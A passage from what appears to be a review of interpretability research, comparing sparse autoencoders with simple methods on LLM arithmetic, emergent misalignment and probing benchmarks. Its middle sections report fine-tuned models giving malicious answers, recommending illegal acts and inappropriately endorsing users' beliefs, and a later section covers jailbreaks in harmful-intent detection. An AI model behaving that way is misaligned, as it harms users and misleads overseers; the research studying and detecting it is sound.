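| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles without the line | Principal components | Polynomial |
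|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had about 86% of the effect of the real activation, compared with about 74% for the same number of principal components. The helix did better even though one of its entries, sin(2πa/2), is zero for every whole number a. This suggests that the helix is closer to what the model uses. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. But principal components did better on the last three tasks, so the model must also represent numbers in ways that the helix leaves out.

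A simple calculation shows what each circle contributes. Suppose the true sum is s, and the model scores each candidate c by adding up four cosines with equal weight:

score = sum of cos(2π(s − c)/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The right answer scores 4, an answer that is off by 1 scores 1.12, and one that is off by 5 scores −0.05. An answer that is off by 10 scores 3.81, because only the largest circle distinguishes it from the right one. If the model works roughly like this, most of its mistakes should be off by a multiple of 10, and Zhou and colleagues had found that 93% of GPT-J's mistakes were.

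Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add with the clock algorithm known from research on grokking. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. At some layers, patching in the nine-entry helix for a + b worked better than patching in 27 principal components.

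They have strong evidence for how GPT-J represents the numbers and where it combines them, but they could not find the step that turns two helices into one. They suspect that the MLPs do this using the trigonometric identities of the clock algorithm, though they did not isolate that calculation in the model.

### A bag of heuristics

Four months earlier, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had concluded that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. The researchers patched individual neurons to find the ones that mattered, also without training a dictionary. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the middle and late layers were enough for most of the models' arithmetic.

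Many of these neurons had recognisable patterns. One neuron in Llama 3 8B was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range, so it helped a little with 226 − 68 = 158. Other neurons responded to an even first number or to a particular remainder. The researchers called each such rule a heuristic, and assigned a neuron to one if the prompts that most activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts the rule covers. This method classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

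They then switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on the sums that the heuristic covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other sums fell less. It didn't fall further because several heuristics contribute to each answer. In a second test, they used the numbers in each problem to work out which heuristics should apply, and switched off neurons from those. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that shouldn't apply.

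The second test is more convincing, because human-made categories could fit many neurons by chance, but a chance fit would not predict which neurons a given sum depends on. Nikankin and colleagues accepted that Fourier features exist but considered them only part of the mechanism.

### Anthropic's graph of 36 + 59

In March 2025, a month after the helix paper, Anthropic published an attribution graph for the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe two routes that run side by side:

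- **Rough size.** Features for numbers of about the right size lead to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", and then to one for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for the last digits lead to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and then to one for sums ending in 5.

Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two routes together give the right answer. The researchers call the features in the middle of each route "lookup table" features because these features seem to store the result of a small sum instead of calculating it. To label the features, the researchers recorded when each one was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

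Anthropic's researchers then suppressed parts of the graph in the real model. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6 in 36, the last-digit route became inactive, the rough-size route stayed active, and the model answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The interventions are therefore better evidence that the two routes are separate than of how each one works.

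When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it described a different method, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Its graph for that conversation contained the same features as before.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. One example was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's numbering counts from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

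They also report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Addition, one of the successes, had the advantage that they could check every feature against a complete table of sums.

### Where the accounts agree and conflict

All three accounts describe a similar process, in which the model estimates the size of the answer, finds its remainders or last digit separately, and combines the results near the end. A "sum ends in 5" feature in the graph, a remainder heuristic in the neurons and a point on the period-10 circle could all describe the same information.

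Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. Any pattern that repeats every ten numbers is exactly a constant plus waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. A feature that is active only for numbers ending in 5 is therefore a sum of waves, and the helix contains three of those five periods. Researchers see many separate rules if they look at neurons one at a time, but a few circles if they fit waves to the whole activation.

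The two explanations also differ in substance. The graph includes features for numbers that start with certain digits, such as 9 or 95. These features depend on how numbers are written and do not correspond to a few regular waves. Anthropic's researchers suggest that such features may account for some of what the helix does not explain.

The accounts also differ on how the model combines the two numbers. In the clock algorithm, the model multiplies sines and cosines, so one procedure covers all sums. In the graph, it looks up a stored result for each pair of digits, and in the heuristics account, many unrelated rules each raise the right answer's score slightly. The patching results for the helix show which information the model uses but not how the model combines it, so they don't establish which account is correct.

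Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, came closer to that step in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as which month comes six months after August. They looked for a small subspace of the activations that holds the sum, and adjusted it until swapping its contents between two prompts changed the answer as predicted. They found that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February, rather than counting around a circle of twelve months. When they copied the subspace's contents from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114.

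Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons of one MLP, about 0.2% of that layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, one for each period. Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, uses 6 + 8 as an example in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The period-2 neurons give 0, and the period-5 and period-10 neurons each give 4, which are the remainders when 14 is divided by 2, 5 and 10.

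These neurons make the clock and heuristic explanations look more compatible. One of the 28 is active when an even number and an odd number are added to give an odd sum. Nikankin and colleagues would call that a heuristic, but it is also half of the period-2 wave. Switching off this neuron and its counterpart for even sums moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers, as expected if the fast waves refine a rough estimate.

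There is also weak evidence of the missing multiplication. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two values computed from the activation. On questions about months, days or hours, in about 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depended on the starting point and the other on the number to add. The clock's identities need products of this kind, such as cos(wa) × cos(wb). In ordinary sums, however, both values depended on both numbers, so Feucht and colleagues have not shown that the neurons follow the identities. They also had to steer with waves ten times their natural size to change the answers, and they did not study how the model converts 14 into February.

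For addition, researchers without dictionaries found a causal handle (the helix and the 28 neurons), readable parts (remainders and ranges) and most of an algorithm that covers thousands of sums. They went beyond the simple methods when they patched neurons individually or trained a subspace to fit a hypothesis. The attribution graph also provided all three, but for one prompt at a time, and it showed links between the steps that researchers had to infer in the helix paper. Without dictionaries, researchers would probably have explained two-digit addition at about the same time, but they might well have missed the sums hidden in journal citations.

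### Emergent misalignment and OpenAI's search

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrowly bad data. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites their rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

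With addition, researchers knew the right answer and could guess at the parts. Here it was unclear what "writes insecure code" and "praises dictators" had in common. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with insecure code and with bad advice on eight other subjects, including health and car maintenance. They then searched for the common factor with a sparse autoencoder, in four steps:

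1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle of GPT-4o. For each latent, they compared its average activation on 44 test questions before and after the bad fine-tuning.
2. They ranked the latents by how much this average had risen and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000, adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and kept the ten latents that produced the most misalignment.
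4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly and gave it a name.

The ranking is itself based on a difference of means:

change in latent i = (average of fᵢ after fine-tuning) − (average of fᵢ before)

Without a dictionary, a researcher would subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and get a single direction. A dictionary divides this change into parts that the researcher can test separately. Suppose fine-tuning raises latent A by 0.4 and latent B by 0.3, and changes nothing else. The plain difference is then close to 0.4 times A's direction plus 0.3 times B's. Steering along it might well cause misalignment, but the researcher couldn't tell which latent was responsible. If only B causes misalignment, steering with each latent separately would show this, even though A changed more.

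The most effective latent was only tenth in the ranking, and the last of the ten that Wang and colleagues at OpenAI kept was 573rd. Latent 10 was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Steering with it raised the original model's misalignment score from 0% to 57%, and steering in the opposite direction suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents had to do with sarcasm, and one that was active on satirical bad advice raised the score to 43%.

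The toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts in 54% of the relevant tests but caused no factual errors, whereas a latent for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors in 22%. A single direction found by subtraction would have blended these effects.

The toxic persona was also useful for detecting misalignment. Its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one among those the researchers fine-tuned on the nine subjects. This activity had already risen noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models' misalignment scores were still zero.

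Wang and colleagues used this to explain why the effect spreads. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character. Some of them are more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those characters, along with their other habits. This explanation is in plain language and is not an algorithm, and the researchers say they have only a limited understanding of how the latents produce particular behaviours. None of the fine-tuned models behaved quite like the original model steered with any single latent.

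Their paper cites earlier evidence that a few directions can account for broad changes in behaviour, including the 2024 work on refusal by Arditi and colleagues. The idea that a small subspace might control emergent misalignment therefore came partly from simple methods, so neither route produced the explanation on its own.

### Persona vectors and other contrasts

Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, start with a character trait and need only a description of it in ordinary language, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). An automated procedure produces responses that show the trait and responses that don't, and the vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets. Developers can then monitor the trait along this direction, or subtract a multiple of the vector to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced.

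To compute a persona vector, researchers first choose a trait, such as malice, and then find its direction, whereas Wang and colleagues named their directions after finding them. As with the directions for truth and deception, a persona vector may also reflect other differences between the two sets of answers, such as subject or tone.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) has this problem with a direction computed from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers. It averages the activations within each answer first, so that long answers don't count for more, and then averages the difference between the two answers across all pairs. According to the paper, the result may still encode content or style. The paper uses the direction only to trace the parts of the model that contribute to it, not to measure misalignment.

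Nadaf used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not yet received any bad training. To control for content, Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf took the four main directions of this difference in each of four subject areas.

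The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score about 0.001. Their shared part had an overlap of only 0.18 with a similar subspace for writing style. Removing the persona subspace throughout a bad fine-tuning run lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

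These results fit Wang and colleagues' idea that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already represents, and they were obtained without an SAE. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there may have been nothing left to generalise. In Nadaf's runs with code, the insecure version also led to no more misaligned answers (1.8% to 5.2%) than the educational version (4.5% to 8.0%), so this model didn't show the contrast that originally defined emergent misalignment.

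### Later work with latents

OpenAI's researchers later identified a weakness in their own ranking. The latents that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour, and the method also requires a second, closely related model for comparison. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced the change in activation with an estimate of each latent's effect:

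attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss on a particular answer changes with the activation. The formula estimates how much less likely the answer would become if the latent's part of the activation were set to its average. Suppose one latent is 4 above its average with a gradient of −0.05, and another is 2 above its average with a gradient of −0.5. Their attributions are 0.2 and 1.0, so the second matters more even though it is closer to its average.

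They computed this for 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, each pair from one model and one prompt, and ranked the latents by the average difference within pairs. The top 100 contained more latents that could steer misalignment than the old ranking's top 100. Like the simple methods, the procedure still relies on a contrast between labelled examples. It uses the SAE only as a source of about two million candidate directions and ignores its encoder, so researchers could apply the same formula to a direction from any source.

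Dupre la Tour and Mossing ran the same search on a second problem, a model that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, and the same latent unexpectedly ranked first. It was most active on heated political argument, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. They named it the "provocative" feature. Two separate contrasts could also have produced two similar vectors, but without the sample of political writing to suggest what they had in common.

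The label given to a latent also depends heavily on the search. One study found that the strongest latent for misalignment represents a toxic character, while the next found that it represents provocative content. Both labels reasonably describe something that steers the model, but neither latent is the single cause of emergent misalignment.

OpenAI's December 2025 post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 latents at the opposite end of the original ranking, those whose activity had fallen most. Several of them concerned advice and explanations. The latent with the largest fall was strongly active at the marker that opens each assistant reply, and it seemed to represent the model's usual helpful persona. Restoring its activity brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models without making them incoherent.

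Steering against these latents in the original model usually had only a limited effect, whereas steering with the toxic persona latent worked in both directions. OpenAI concluded that bad training both strengthens harmful characters and weakens the helpful one that would otherwise suppress them. A plain difference of means adds both changes into one vector. Subtracting that vector might well repair the model, but it would not show that there were two changes.

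Both routes therefore gave researchers a way to turn emergent misalignment up and down. The dictionary provided most of the readable names, since in a contrast the researchers supply the name themselves. Only the dictionary separated the harmful personas from the loss of the helpful one. Neither route has yet produced an algorithm that explains how a question about making money quickly activates a toxic persona in a fine-tuned model, or how that persona leads to a suggestion to sell counterfeit goods.

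## Benchmarks: simple methods against sparse autoencoders

The comparisons so far rely on separate studies, which mostly used different models and data. A benchmark removes these differences by testing every method on the same model, concepts and examples. Researchers published three such benchmarks in early 2025, and SAEs did worse than simple methods in all of them.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written labels for the latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for these models. In principle, the SAEs therefore already had a latent for every concept.

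For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary ones. This training data cost less than a cent per concept. In the detection task, each method scored about 72 new texts for whether they contained the concept. Some were deliberately difficult because they used a related word in a different sense.

In the steering task, the researchers added a multiple of each method's direction while Gemma answered everyday instructions. They tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions and measured the result on the other half. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

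score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 1, 1 and 2 points scores 1.2, but any zero makes the whole score zero. A fluent answer that never mentions the concept therefore scores zero, and so does gibberish about the concept.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
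| SAE, latent chosen with the training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without any activations | 0.914 | – |
| Trained steering direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Most of the SAE's deficit in detection came from the labels on its latents. When the researchers ignored these labels and used the training examples to pick a latent, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary usually contained a suitable latent. The task was also fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so a high score is weak evidence that a method found the model's own representation of a concept.

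Simple methods did less well at steering than the ranking suggests. The difference of means beat the SAE in 58.7% of comparisons (counting ties as half), but most of its lead came from the earlier layer of each model, where it scored 0.297 against the SAE's 0.177 in the smaller model and 0.322 against 0.191 in the larger one. In the later layers, the scores were 0.178 against 0.151 and 0.158 against 0.140. Both methods scored far below prompting.

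The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well. Marks and Tegmark had found much the same for truth in the smaller of their two main models. Using the training data to pick sparse autoencoder latents didn't improve steering. A direction from a probe or a sparse autoencoder can therefore predict well but change behaviour poorly.

### A rebuttal with better labels

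Wu and colleagues suspected that the SAEs scored badly partly because Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) tested this with labels written by people. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users attach tags such as "baseball" to their questions. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well a high share predicted each tag. They dropped tags that were rare and latents with little estimated influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches between latents and tags.

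Steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents gave scores close to AxBench's figure for LoRA on several forums, although prompting still did better. Removing the filter for influence on the output changed the scores only modestly. Latents that matched a tag well therefore usually steered the model towards it too, a better result than AxBench would suggest.

The rebuttal shows that SAEs contain many latents that steer well. It doesn't show that these latents steer better than a difference of means would on the same concepts, because Jørgensen and Hansen took most of their baseline scores from AxBench, which tested different concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with Neuronpedia's labels, so the tags were probably easier to steer towards.

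The selection of concepts also favoured the SAE. AxBench sampled concepts from the whole list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched the dictionary for the concepts that its latents matched best. A researcher who needs a direction for a particular behaviour can't select for a good match in this way.

LoRA may also have been a weak baseline. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tuned LoRA's learning rate and reports a score of 0.914 on 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.64 in the original study. Differences in judging could explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that the methods compared with LoRA would have fallen well short of a more carefully tuned version.

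### Probes trained on difficult data

An SAE discards some of the information in the activations, so it can do little to improve a classifier when there are plenty of clean, labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore looked for an advantage under harder conditions, such as scarce or noisy data. If a concept corresponds to a few latents, a probe restricted to those latents should need fewer examples and be less affected by bad ones.

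The study used 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising basketball players to guessing whether a headline appeared on the front page. Its SAE probes were logistic regressions fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five ordinary classifiers on the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

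With so many probes and tasks, some SAE probes would win by luck. To avoid counting those wins, the researchers chose the best method for each task on validation data, then measured it on test data. They did this once with the SAE probes among the options and once without, so the difference between the two test results is the gain from having the SAE. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, who led the study, write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAEs at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but the advantage disappeared once they stopped picking the winner by its test score.

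With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The harder conditions didn't help:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Imbalanced data | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
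| Mislabelled data | Up to half of the labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with, for example, translated text or altered names | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

One failure on shifted data came from a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. A probe that depends on this latent will fail in the same way, whereas a probe on the raw activations can use anything that the two languages share.

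SAEs did better at finding mistakes in datasets. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known grammar dataset labels as correct. A panel of three language models judged many of these labels wrong, and disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Logistic regression also flagged such sentences, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled examples, presumably because the SAE had learned it without seeing the faulty labels.

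In a second dataset, a latent active on punctuation revealed that AI-written text more often ended in a full stop. The researchers later found the same flaw by running a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most. Kantamneni and Engels still found the SAE easier to use for this, because Neuronpedia already provides the labels and examples. They also note that a single probe might miss a flaw that is only the second or third strongest clue.

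Stronger baselines also explain part of the disagreement with earlier, more positive work. In Kantamneni and colleagues' first test, SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's highest value over the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%. When the baselines also included a probe that reads the whole prompt and learns which tokens to attend to, the figure fell to 8.7%.

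In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found the same issue in another paper, which favoured SAE classifiers but compared them only with last-token baselines. They caution that the two studies also differ in other ways, so the baselines may not explain the whole disagreement.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) repeated the test on eight text-classification datasets, where SAE probes and probes on raw activations both scored 92.21. Calculating the latents' strengths separately for each activation, instead of using a trained encoder, raised the SAE probes' score to 92.38. The trained encoder therefore lowers the score, but too little to change the overall conclusion.

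A reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post objected that the test would be unfair even to a perfect SAE. The researchers used layer 20 for every task, where the baselines did best on average, but the model might represent a given concept with a few clear latents at some other layer. An ordinary probe at layer 20 can still combine hundreds of weak clues, which a probe limited to a few latents can't do. Someone replied that this does favour ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that testing more layers would make a big difference.

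### Harmful intent on unfamiliar prompts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar data, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents has less opportunity to learn accidental differences between its training sets. In 2025 they tested this on a practical safety task, detecting whether a user's prompt has harmful intent. They labelled prompts by what the user wanted, not by whether the model refused, so a harmful request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak (wording meant to get around the model's safeguards) worked.

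They trained probes for Gemma 2 9B on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful requests used one of four jailbreaks, and some of the harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked for something innocent, such as counting its words. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used two new jailbreaks and two new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. A probe that only recognised alarming words or familiar jailbreaks would do badly on these test prompts.

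A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents did very well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. This probe wasn't limited to a few latents, so the SAE must have discarded or distorted some of the relevant information.

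The SAE did help the researchers prepare the data. It revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets, and the researchers removed these differences before the comparison. This may have helped the linear probe, which could otherwise have learned them. The researchers thought they could probably have found the differences without an SAE, given more time.

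The team then gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They based this decision on several results, including AxBench, the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and failed attempts to use SAEs to remove knowledge from models. They also cited known defects, such as latents that don't activate on examples they should cover. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but they expected SAEs to remain helpful for investigating puzzling behaviour. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 later the same year.

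Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, argued in the comments that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that the answer could be no even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly. He also doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability when researchers use it as a classifier without examining its direction. On that view, the result shows that detecting harmful intent doesn't require interpretability, not that SAEs are bad at interpretability.

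Marks would prefer tests in which people read the latents and remove the ones that a classifier shouldn't use. For example, they could stop an occupation classifier from relying on gender without having any examples labelled by gender. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words had also worked well on that task.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly lower score for the SAE would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap meant the SAE had failed to find the right concept. This may be because the SAE missed a concept that the model uses, or because the model does not represent "harmful intent" as a single concept.

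Another commenter in the thread developed the second possibility. The model might use a concept that almost matches the human concept of harmful intent but differs in a few cases. An SAE that captured the model's concept perfectly would then score lower than a probe trained on human labels, because those labels define the right answer. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt, so that success would depend on what the model represents rather than on what people mean by "harmful".

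### Using an SAE to clean up a direction

The two approaches can also be combined, since an SAE might help remove the unwanted differences that a difference of means picks up from its two sets of examples. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) found the latents whose average strength differed most between the two sets. They rebuilt every activation from those latents alone, added back the SAE's reconstruction error, and then computed a difference of means or trained a probe as usual.

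For the difference of means, one can write down exactly what this removes. The ordinary difference is

r = Σ (change in a latent's average strength × its direction) + change in average error

where the sum runs over all latents. The filtered version leaves out the latents with the smallest changes. Each of them contributes little to r, so filtering matters only if there are many of them and they add up. It can't remove an unwanted difference that is large, such as a consistent difference in topic, because the latents for it are among those it keeps.

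The researchers tested six behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including sycophancy and refusal, with 50 prompts each. The success rate is the increase in the share of answers showing the desired behaviour. These are the averages over all six:

| Method | No filtering | 1,000 latents | 2,000 latents | 5,000 latents | 10,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
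| Linear probe | 17.3% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 12.3% |

The paper reports that filtering improved results for most behaviours, but for each behaviour it compares the unfiltered method with the best of the four filtered versions. With any fixed number of latents, filtering never improved the probe's average. It improved the difference of means by at most 3.7 percentage points, which is about two prompts out of 50. Filtering might slightly improve steering with a difference of means, but the experiment is too small to be sure.

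The gap was larger when researchers steered with a difference of means computed in the SAE's latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues tested this on CLaS-Bench, which measures how well a method makes Llama 3.1 8B answer relevantly in a chosen language. It scored 42.3, while an ordinary difference of means scored 84.5. The two methods steered at different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

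### Which directions the later layers respond to

All of these benchmarks depend on human labels. Another way to compare directions is to change an activation along each one and measure how strongly the later layers respond. Models tend to suppress small changes to their activations, so a direction that affects the later layers even when the change is small may be one that the model uses.

In preliminary experiments in 2026, researchers took three models from different families and rotated activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction, without changing their length. They then measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved. Small rotations towards difference-of-means directions for language, programming language and gender had a strong effect. SAE directions needed much larger rotations, and in most cases behaved like random directions.

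Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used nearly the same set-up but asked whether a model responds more readily to a single direction than to a mixture of two. They summarised the answer with an exponent p. Let s₁ and s₂ be the amounts of change along the two directions, each divided by the amount that is just enough to produce a clear response on its own. A mixture then produces a clear response when

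s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ = 1

If p is 2, only the total size of the change matters, and the model gives the single directions no special treatment. If p is above 2, a mixture needs a larger total change than either direction alone. For two equally effective directions in equal parts, the required change relative to a single direction is √2 × 2^(−1/p):

| Type of direction | Average p | Extra change needed for an equal mixture |
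|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2.42 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 4.3% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 0.8% |

SAE directions differ from random ones. The 95% confidence intervals for the difference of means (2.29 to 2.62) and the SAE latents (2.14 to 2.47) overlap, so the experiment doesn't clearly separate these two methods. The SAE results come from only one model and 33 very active latents.

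The two results are compatible because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim adjusted for how strongly the model responds to each direction on its own. A difference of means may have a larger effect at a given strength even though the model also responds to SAE directions in a somewhat special way. This could happen if a contrast such as English against Mandarin combines many smaller features that all affect the model in the same way.

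Neither test can identify the model's concepts with certainty. In early searches for directions with a high p, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They also note that models might suppress small changes for reasons unrelated to individual features.

### From a good score to an explanation

In AxBench and both probing studies, the researchers chose the concept and supplied labelled examples before the comparison began. This setup suits simple methods and doesn't test the main argument for SAEs, that they can reveal unexpected concepts. Wu and colleagues point out that supervised methods need to know the concept in advance. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, but see a stronger case for an SAE when researchers can reuse its latents for many questions or for discovery.

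These conditions match many of the cases in which researchers explained a behaviour quickly. Someone who wants to study a newly reported behaviour often has a name for it and can collect examples within days. The benchmarks suggest that training an SAE first would rarely give them a better detector or steering direction, and would usually take longer. This evidence about the lag is fairly strong at the predictive level but weaker at the causal level, because the simple methods steered poorly in AxBench and it remains unclear after the rebuttal how well the best latents compare with them.

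The benchmarks provide no evidence about the algorithmic level, because a direction can steer a model without being part of the computation that normally produces the behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues in which an activation has two entries. The first tracks a concept, but later layers don't use it. The second could change the answer, but it is normally zero.

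A prompt with the concept might have the activation (1, 0), and a prompt without it might have (−1, 0). A researcher tests the direction (0.71, 0.71) by copying the first prompt's component along it into the second. The components are 0.71 and −0.71, so this adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (1, 1), to the second activation, which becomes (0, 1). The answer changes because the second entry is now active, although the model never uses that entry for this concept on ordinary prompts.

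A steering benchmark would count this as a success, whether the direction came from a contrast or an SAE. To rule it out, researchers have to trace how the direction arises from the input and what the later layers normally do with it. Attribution graphs attempt this, but none of these benchmarks tested them.

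## Discovery: what was found without a hypothesis

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs did badly in the benchmarks because these tested concepts that researchers had chosen in advance. They accept that SAEs may be worse than simple methods at acting on known concepts, but consider them especially good at finding unknown ones, for which nobody can yet put together contrasting examples.

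A familiar concept can be unknown in this sense. For example, a researcher who wants to know why people click on some headlines may not think of surprise as a reason. An SAE supplies a list of concepts to check against the clicks. In an earlier study, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on embeddings (vectors that each summarise a whole text), kept the latents that predicted an outcome such as a headline's popularity, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, prompting a language model, or the same procedure without the SAE.

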